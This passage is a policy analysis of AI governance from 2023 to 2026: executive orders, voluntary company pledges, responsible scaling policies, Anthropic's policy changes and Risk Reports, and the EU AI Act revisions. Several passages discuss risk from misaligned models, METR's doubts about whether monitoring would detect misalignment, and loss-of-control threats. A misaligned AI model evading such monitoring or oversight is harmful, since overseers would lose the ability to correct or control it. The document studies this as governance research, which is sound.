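The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about a fifth of the main threshold, so the rule targeted the next generation of models.

Biden based the order on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president require companies to supply information about industries that matter to national defense. This let him act without a vote in Congress but limited what he could ask for. The order made companies hand over the results of their safety tests but gave no one the power to stop a model, so it was still a modest rule. Some advocates hoped the office receiving the reports could later take on a larger role. In January 2024 the White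 House said the Commerce Department had begun to compel reports. In September the department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reporting.

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the fact sheet that announced the pledges, states that the administration was already developing an executive order. The pledges and the order were therefore parts of one plan, and the order might have looked much the same without the pledges, even though moving from promises to legal duties within about three months looks like a ratchet. The pledges may have helped in a smaller way, since a company that had publicly promised to run red-team tests could hardly object to reporting the results. To meet the standard of Pahle and colleagues, someone would still have to show that company resistance had been a real barrier.

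### How far the companies kept their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, for 480 scores in total. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by December 31, 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

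The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had signed more than 15 months before the cutoff, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

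The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average was 17% according to the abstract and 22.9% according to the results section; the company scores described in the paper average 17%. Some of the companies that scored zero mostly do not develop models. The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and only they had tested for every risk on the list. All 16 companies had published what their models could do, which also helps promote the models.

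A company that acted on its commitments can still score low if it didn't disclose what it did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed the company's behavior, because the company might have done the same without it.

Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Sixteen companies promised to protect their models from theft, but 11 of them gave no public evidence of doing so. Anyone who stopped worrying about theft because of these promises was therefore relying on companies most of which had not publicly shown that they were keeping them. The study did not examine whether anyone had stopped worrying.

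### The revocation and what survived it

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other actions. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to undo whatever conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI. Some parts of the 2023 program fared much better than others.

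| Office, rule or practice | After January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Compulsory reports above 10^26 operations | Ended with the order, before the Commerce Department had finished its permanent rule |
| US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department founded in November 2023 to test models | Became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and testing stayed voluntary |
| Chief AI officers and safeguards for federal agencies' own use of AI | New White House guidance in April 2025 kept the officers and a set of minimum safeguards |
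| The 10^26 threshold | California legislators used it in SB 1047 and again in SB 53 |
| The 2023 company pledges | Stayed in place, since the revocation did not undo them |

The legal duty ended while the voluntary pledges lasted, even though a pledge should be easier to reverse. The duty depended on one person's signature, and the next president opposed it. The pledges probably lasted because they required so little that nobody needed to withdraw them. The 10^26 threshold survived because a legislature outside the president's control had copied it. This is the best evidence for a ratchet, since later bills reused a definition from an earlier measure, though legislators might have picked such a round number on their own.

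A change of government explains the revocation much better than complacency does. In December 2023, weeks after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it, and the Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise on the grounds that the order hindered innovation. This was backlash against a rule they considered excessive, whereas complacency would have meant thinking that existing rules were enough. The public had not relaxed either, since Pew found Americans about as worried about AI in 2025 as in 2023.

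Complacency might still explain why the order was so easy to revoke. Congress had almost fifteen months to put the reporting rule into a statute, which Trump could not have cancelled alone. In July 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill that would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, but the bill never passed. The order may have contributed by making legislation seem less urgent, but ordinary gridlock would have been enough to block it. Different parties controlled the House and the Senate, and Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, even though no executive order had taken the place of one.

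### Voluntary arrangements return in 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order of his own on testing advanced models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft he had refused to sign on May 21, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. One clause rules out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing.

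Some lawyers thought the order could lead to stronger controls. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary in form but points to the institutions it builds. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests it could be a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline but refused to disclose its contents, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). On August 4 they went through it with more than ten companies at a closed meeting, according to Gao's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026). The framework covers only closed models, not those whose weights anyone can download. Before the meeting, five Democratic senators had written to the White House asking for the criteria and for legislation instead of shifting instructions.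 The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for its publication because Congress was working on rules for frontier AI and needed to see it.

Meanwhile, the government was also taking compulsory measures. Gao reports that in mid-June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, with officials approving each user. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the result a system of "soft compliance", in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. Federal officials therefore did exercise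 strong control in 2026, but they seem to have done so because of alarm about hacking and by using existing export law. The new testing process can hardly have contributed, since it was not due until August.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another set of pledges, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Some were already doing parts of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nobody announced any means of enforcing it.

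The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI drew much the same reactions as the 2023 pledges. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path toward self-regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

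The government's position had changed, however. In 2023 the White House said that managing AI would require new laws. The 2026 accord says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. On the day he signed it, Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and promised not to support guardrails. If modest rules breed complacency, we would expect officials to make statements like this. But Trump had opposed such rules long before the accord, and in December 2025 he had issued an order against state AI laws, so the accord gave him another argument for a position he already held.

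The 2026 arrangements also give later lawmakers less to build on than Biden's order did. California could copy the 10^26 threshold because it was public, whereas the NSA's threshold is classified. The next president can also cancel the June order as quickly as Trump cancelled Biden's.

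## Company safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the White House pledges promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, but they did not say what they would do if they found one. A *safety framework* is a company's written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The testing group ARC Evals, now called METR, developed the idea with several companies under the name *responsible scaling policy*, or RSP. *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices* (2023) explains that an RSP sets out what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until the protections improve. Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a few months.

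### From a threshold to a response

Anthropic's treatment of chemical and biological weapons shows how a framework is meant to work. A model crossed the threshold if it could seriously help people with modest resources and expertise make such a weapon. The company tested new models against this threshold, starting with quick tests of biological knowledge. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to have its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards in place. These include classifiers that scan requests and answers and block dangerous content, and enough security to make it unlikely that criminals could steal the model's weights. If the safeguards were not ready, the company was supposed to pause.

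The test turned out to be the weak part. In announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that passing them does not show the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 anyway, as a precaution. The company says the policy led it to develop better classifiers than it otherwise would have, which is a direct benefit (b in the earlier formula) whatever the policy did to the chances of a law.

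### The dispute of autumn 2023

An argument about these policies began in October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Most of the people involved agreed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but they disagreed about whether companies' promises would make laws more or less likely.

Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy, gave the most detailed case for a ratchet in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and might as well ask companies to write that condition into an RSP. He thought companies would agree to this more readily than to an immediate pause, because the strictest conditions would apply only to models that did not exist yet. Once most companies had signed, the obvious next step for governments would be to deal with the few that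 had not. The table compares his plan with what had happened by late 2026.

| Step in Hubinger's plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies promise to stop scaling at certain capability levels until they meet safety targets | Twelve companies had frameworks by early 2026, but Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause |
| Governments use these promises as the basis for hard regulation | California, New York and the EU require frameworks, but largely let companies choose their own thresholds |
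| Researchers learn to check whether a model is safe by understanding how it works inside | Not achieved |
| Governments block further scaling of models that might take over until they pass such a check | No government has done this |

Governments built on the frameworks mainly by requiring what the leading companies were already doing, as the experiments on corporate pledges would suggest.

Christiano (2023), another supporter, was more guarded. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he thought a very good responsible scaling policy (RSP) might cut the risk by a factor of ten, but that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. He expected RSPs to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have "significant reservations" about them if he thought they made it less likely. He also conceded that calling the policies "responsible" might give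 a false sense of security.

Karnofsky (2023), who disclosed in *We're Not Ready* that he was married to Anthropic's president, would have paused AI development worldwide if it had been up to him. But he thought RSPs could attract people who did not share his fears, and so build a wide consensus that some conditions would justify a pause. He acknowledged that governments might refrain from regulating because of RSPs, or copy them into law. He answered that governments will treat industry standards as a minimum if there is strong political support for tougher rules, and that if there is little support, standards that include a conditional pause are a clear gain. He is convincing about the case where support is weak, since there is little to lose when strong controls have almost no chance. But his argument about strong support assumes that the frameworks do not themselves reduce that support,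 and critics expected them to reduce it.

Campos (2023), who had worked on AI standards, made the main critique in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, which compared RSPs with the way other dangerous industries manage risk. American nuclear regulators require a reactor design to keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year. RSPs gave no such number, so if a company called a disaster "unlikely" and it happened anyway, nobody could tell whether the company had been careless or unlucky. RSPs also had no systematic way to look for unforeseen risks. Some versions allowed a company that considers itself responsible, as Campos pointed out every company does, to carry on with a dangerous model to keep up with less responsible rivals. Campos called this a "white knight clause".

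Campos argued that without these numbers, policymakers would not be able to tell a weak RSP from a strong one. Companies would push for the weak one, and governments would probably accept it because it would seem to require no trade-off between safety and progress. He wanted companies to keep their policies but give them a plainer name, such as "voluntary safety commitments", and point readers to the regulation that would be sufficient. Raimi gave climate campaigners similar advice.

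A commenter on Campos's essay replied that everyone already agreed that current RSPs were insufficient. The commenter thought the question was whether writing them into law would make better laws easier to pass later, and that only someone who expected AI to advance extremely fast had reason to doubt that it would, because slower progress would leave many more chances to revise the rules. The calculation with a three-year deadline depended on timing in the same way. The commenter expected new chances to come in quick succession as AI became more important to the economy. Rules in California, New York and the EU partly support this prediction, although they do not yet go much beyond the frameworks.

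Campos also asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers to estimate the annual chance that a model at the ASL-3 level would cause human extinction. Several estimates were above 1%, and the highest was 5%. These figures remain largely untested, because even at 5% a year, the chance of getting from May 2025 to the end of 2026 without a catastrophe would be over 90%.

### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

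In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, the advocacy group Control AI claims to have stopped the Bletchley summit from endorsing RSPs and notes that the prime minister would not use the term when asked. Campaigners tend to overstate their influence, but the official record shows that ministers did not consider company policies sufficient. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the session on "responsible capability scaling", chaired by Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan, concluded that company policies "are just the baseline" and do not replace the need for governments to regulate. Another session, led by Singapore's Josephine Teo, raised the possibility of pausing some aspects of frontier development.

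In *On the UK Summit*, Mowshowitz (2023) saw the safety policies that the biggest developers, even Meta, had published for the summit as a success, because outsiders could now compare the policies and press for improvements or laws.

At the second summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024, sixteen companies turned this into a joint pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists among the signatories Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, the Emirati organizations G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, the South Korean companies Naver and Samsung, and China's Zhipu.ai. This extended participation beyond the White House pledges, which had included no companies from Asia or the Middle East. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had added more signatories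 by February 2025.

The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The pledge committed most of the world's leading developers to a conditional pause, but it let each company set its own thresholds and decide whether it had reached them, and it gave no one the power to enforce it.

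At least six companies that signed the Seoul commitments still had no safety framework in early 2026, about a year after the deadline. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, count 12 companies with frameworks by then, compared with 16 original signatories and at least two later ones. Some of the 12 frameworks may be vague or incomplete. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have frameworks, so the gap matters less for the most dangerous models than the count suggests. But these three companies adopted their frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge cannot have caused them to do so.

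An earlier promise had also gone badly. At Bletchley, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access by late April 2024.

At Seoul, the governments still spoke of severe risks, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records their support for further editions of an international scientific report on AI safety. The Paris summit had a different purpose, reflected in its new name, the AI Action Summit. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes a meeting devoted largely to economic opportunity, with twelve-figure investment announcements. The US and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. US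 Vice President JD Vance told the audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety," as Whittlestone recalls in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. Soon afterward, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

This change counts against the ratchet claim, since two summits on safety did not make a third one likely. It is much weaker evidence for complacency. Kraus attributes the change to the Trump administration, competition with China, industry pressure and AI's commercial success. Whittlestone suggests changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of a race. Neither thinks governments had concluded from the company frameworks that the problem was under control. The change had also started before most of the frameworks existed. By late 2023, France was arguing against regulating general-purpose models, although it had once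 proposed extending the EU's AI Act to them. Kraus connects this with the rise of the French developer Mistral.

The institutions held up better than the agenda. Kraus notes that several of the national safety institutes were still working together on tests for AI threats in 2025. By contrast, a pledge AI companies made at the 2024 Munich Security Conference to limit AI's risks to elections expired at the end of that year, and the 2025 conference did nothing to replace it. Unlike a pledge, which somebody has to renew, a permanent office with a budget can keep working when politicians lose interest.

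### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrow its safety procedures. The policy always had an exception, which later widened. According to Williams and Freund, the first version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections, in which case Anthropic would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Campos had complained about this kind of clause in 2023, but noted that Anthropic's version was weak.

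On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0, which no longer implied that the company would pause on its own. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic gave three reasons of its own:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action.
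- The political climate had turned against regulation, and the federal government had done little about AI safety.
- One company could not meet the requirements for the most capable models alone. The research organization RAND considers the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. That is a serious flaw in any framework a company enforces on itself, and more detailed thresholds would not fix it. An outside body with access to the evidence and the power to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold might fix it, but the framework would then no longer be voluntary.

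Anthropic's new policy keeps the protections the company had already built but drops some it had only promised. Anthropic still commits to ASL-3 safeguards regardless of what its competitors do. It now recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, and will do so itself if others do or if it has a clear lead. The policy adds a public list of safety goals, which the company calls nonbinding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. These changes mostly replace a limit on the company's conduct with disclosure. They are also in tension with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy models with intolerable risks, though Anthropic sets its own risk thresholds and can change them.

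Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to think it was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not have honored. They had never thought a pause was likely. They worry most that other companies, many of which modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their own without adopting the added disclosure. They also argue that a company that thinks only collective action can work should campaign harder for regulation. A few months later Amodei called for the government to have the power to block unsafe models, though he gave new evidence of danger as his main reason.

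### Risk Reports and outside reviewers

The disclosure that replaced the pledge has produced unwelcome information. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months, and revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. The classifiers were the best example of a framework making a company safer. For those eleven months, anyone who relied on them, including Anthropic, was more reassured than they should have been. But outsiders know about the gap because the company had committed to publishing such reports.

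In October, METR reviewed the section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

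In its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR had much more access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which may well be true. Readers then have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they cannot see. That is still better than trusting only the company, and METR was free to state its overall conclusions and to say that redactions had occurred.

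The reports are hard to dismiss as pure safety-washing, because a company that only wanted to look safe would not have invited the criticism in both reviews. Still, the reviewers could do little about what they found. METR could publish its doubts but could not make Anthropic change a safeguard or hold back a model.

### Who was reassured

If safety-washing worked on governments, some official should have treated the frameworks as a reason not to legislate. The closest case comes from Britain. In May 2024, Computer Weekly asked the technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough given that testers lacked access. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". It was using a pledge to deflect a question about law, but the answer came from a press office, and that government lost power in July. Kraus recounts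 that the Labour government that followed had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, then kept delaying its bill while it published a plan for AI opportunities. Hopes for economic growth explain that delay better than the Seoul pledge does.

France, Germany and Italy came closer to using self-regulation as an argument against law. In late 2023, their joint paper asked the EU to rely on it for general-purpose models. They said they wanted European companies to be able to compete, and their case did not depend on evidence that company frameworks kept people safe. The EU still adopted binding duties for these models the following year. Vance's complaint in Paris was about "hand-wringing about safety", and a politician who thinks the danger is exaggerated does not need a company's framework to reassure him.

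Legislators who cited the frameworks mostly did so to require them. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework and follow it. This is good evidence for a ratchet, and stronger evidence than a speech, because lawmakers adopted the basic design of the voluntary policies. Yet a legal duty to follow a framework also gives a company a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic now publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin calls this document weaker than the RSP and says it contains nothing binding about models the company uses only internally. Amodei replied that the company needs the flexibility.

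People who followed AI safety closely were the most likely to have been reassured. Williams and Freund observe that many of them took Anthropic's promise to pause as binding, despite the exception, and that the company did not correct them. Some of them might have campaigned for a legal pause. Hubinger's essay had urged such campaigners to ask for good RSPs instead, and he wanted governments as well as companies to adopt them. Anyone who took this advice spent effort on a company promise to pause that lasted less than two and a half years. This is the kind of crowding out that Malhotra and colleagues found among activists, though nobody has measured how many people changed their plans or established whether a legal pause had any chance in 2023. A commenter on Hubinger's essay had objected that a company pausing alone would face the same competition that was driving it to scale, and that an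 outside body should therefore decide when a pause ends. Anthropic described competition in much the same way when it dropped the promise.

By October 2026, some close observers were openly critical of Anthropic. Calvin listed nine complaints about the company, including its dropped promise to pause, its deals for $500 billion in computing power, and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz gave a more mixed verdict, saying that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment".

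In his reply to Calvin, Amodei admitted some mistakes but defended the changes to the RSP. He listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, including its support for SB 53, its strict filtering of biological content and its delay in releasing Mythos. He argued that a company at the frontier is far better able to raise standards across the industry. Other companies did copy Anthropic's first framework, which supports his argument. But the same reasoning makes it very hard for Anthropic to stop, because a company that paused for long would lose the position that gives it much of its influence.

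## The European Union's AI Act after its adoption

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, with its rules due to start applying at different dates over the next three years. The EU began revising it before most of those rules applied, which makes the Act a test of whether AI rules are hard to reverse once passed. In July 2026, a law called the digital omnibus delayed the rules on risky uses of AI by a year or more. It barely changed the duties on general-purpose models, and it added a new ban.

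### Tiers, models and the bargain of 2023

The Act sorts most AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a few practices, such as unfairly scoring people in ways that threaten their rights. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or runs a safety function in a medical device, must meet detailed requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. Chatbots must tell users that they are AI, and deepfakes need labels. Most other systems have few new duties.

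General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme because one model can serve thousands of uses. Legislators gave their developers separate duties, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces through its AI Office. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer has to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risk", also have to address large-scale harms such as biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, which is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order and low enough to cover GPT-4.

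The Act nearly lost these duties in late 2023. In June, the European Parliament had voted to make every developer of such a model identify and reduce foreseeable risks. The joint paper from France, Germany and Italy that November proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. The December compromise kept binding duties and fines, but only developers in the top tier had to reduce large-scale risks. Developers could follow a code of practice to show that they were complying. Self-regulation therefore did not replace binding law, which would have been the plainest form of crowding out, though the three governments did get a narrower law than Parliament had wanted.

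The Act is mostly a modest rule for these models, since developers do not need permission to train or release them. But it also gives the Commission a strong control, the power to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Legislators included that power in the 2024 text and set it to take effect two years later.

### The Code of Practice

*Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the code for general-purpose models was due on May 2, 2025, and came out on July 10. Thirteen independent experts drafted it. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers, and the chapter on safety and security is for those whose models carry systemic risk.

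Under the safety chapter, a company writes a safety framework, much as it would under the Seoul commitments. The company assesses each model for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept and goes ahead with a model only if the risk is within that limit. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release and normally brings in outside evaluators. It also reports serious incidents, within two days if a model has badly disrupted critical infrastructure.

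Anthropic signed the Code, so it remained committed to this condition after it dropped its own promise to pause. The company still sets its own limit, but the AI Office can now demand to see the reasoning and fine a developer that does not comply with the Act.

The experts softened the Code as they wrote it. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk. The final version has ten, though the experts merged some of the 16. By the third draft they had also removed the key performance indicators, which would have given outsiders something definite to check. Campos had found this missing from company frameworks.

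Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still demonstrate by other means that it complies with the underlying duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A signature may therefore show only that a company wanted easier treatment from its regulator.

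Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. In a statement quoted in Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*, the company called other requirements in the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "an over-reach". Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

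The US administration criticized the Code too. Others thought it too weak. During the drafting, several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that companies could treat some risks to fundamental rights and democracy as optional. Both sides argued about what the Code required, not about whether it would make people complacent. The closest thing to a warning about false reassurance came a year later, from groups that feared the Commission would not use its new powers.

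### From proposal to omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed to delay and simplify parts of the Act. It wanted to start the high-risk rules only once technical standards or other guidance were available. It also wanted to stop requiring companies to make their staff competent in AI and to register systems they had judged exempt from the high-risk rules. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) estimated savings of about €297 million to €433 million. The Commission did no impact assessment because, it said, the changes were "technical in nature".

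Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, accepted the delay but replaced the floating start with fixed dates. They kept lighter versions of the training and registration duties. They reached a deal on May 7, 2026. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have started.

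| Part of the Act | Original rule | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | From August 2, 2026 | From December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | From August 2, 2027 | From August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | From August 2, 2026 | Systems already on the market have until December 2, 2026 |
| Staff training in AI | Ensure a sufficient level of knowledge | Take measures to support learning, with no set level |
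| Machinery | Act applies directly | Similar requirements to come through machinery law |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from December 2, 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | From August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later | Unchanged |

The ban on nudifier apps was not in the Commission's proposal. *AI Omnibus deal puts an end to nudifiers* (Renew Europe, 2026) credits the liberal group in Parliament with the amendment. The amendment followed a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. *The EU simplifies the AI Act and bans 'nudifier' apps* (Kiorri and Yilmaz, 2026) also mentions fake explicit images of Italy's prime minister. Reopening the Act to simplify it also gave people who wanted more regulation a chance to change it.

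The omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, which now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own or a sister company's general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the office can carry out inspections and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover.

The change to the rules on general-purpose models was small. The Commission can no longer formally approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a kind of secondary legislation. It must still publish an assessment of whether each code is adequate, and developers can still rely on a code it finds adequate. EU lawmakers reasoned that the codes have "limited legal effect" and do not need formal approval.

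### Competitiveness, late standards or complacency

The Commission gave two reasons for loosening the Act. The first was competitiveness. *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (European Commission, 2026) describes the omnibus as part of an agenda "to boost Europe's competitiveness". The second was that the high-risk rules were not ready to apply. The organizations writing the technical standards were late, as were the governments that had to appoint national authorities. Member states had until August 2025 to notify the Commission of their main contact point for enforcement, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

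PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Parliament's March position supported the delay for the same reasons, so that guidance and standards would be ready. Arba Kokalari, who steered the bill through the internal market committee, put more weight on competitiveness. In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, Kokalari wanted Europe to make AI easier to use and "not punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products". Speaking for the member states, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called the law a step toward "a more competitive European Union" in a Council statement published as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

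Officials did not argue in any of these statements that AI had become less dangerous or that existing rules controlled the danger. Kokalari's phrase "safe products" comes closest, but it presumably refers to goods that other EU safety laws already cover. The Council statement also describes the AI law as part of a much larger program. Since February 2025, the Commission had proposed ten packages to simplify EU law, on subjects including farming, chemicals and defense. Complacency about AI cannot explain why the EU was loosening its rules on chemicals at the same time.

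The EU seems to have reopened the Act because of concerns about competitiveness, and the longest delays fell on the high-risk rules because the standards were not ready. If they had been, the Commission would have had a much weaker case for delay, but it would probably still have tried to cut paperwork for smaller companies.

Governments may have become complacent before the delay, setting up the authorities the Act needed slowly because they thought passing it had settled the matter. Their slowness then became a reason for delay. But a shortage of money or specialists would have had the same effect, and the cause cannot be determined from the stated reasons.

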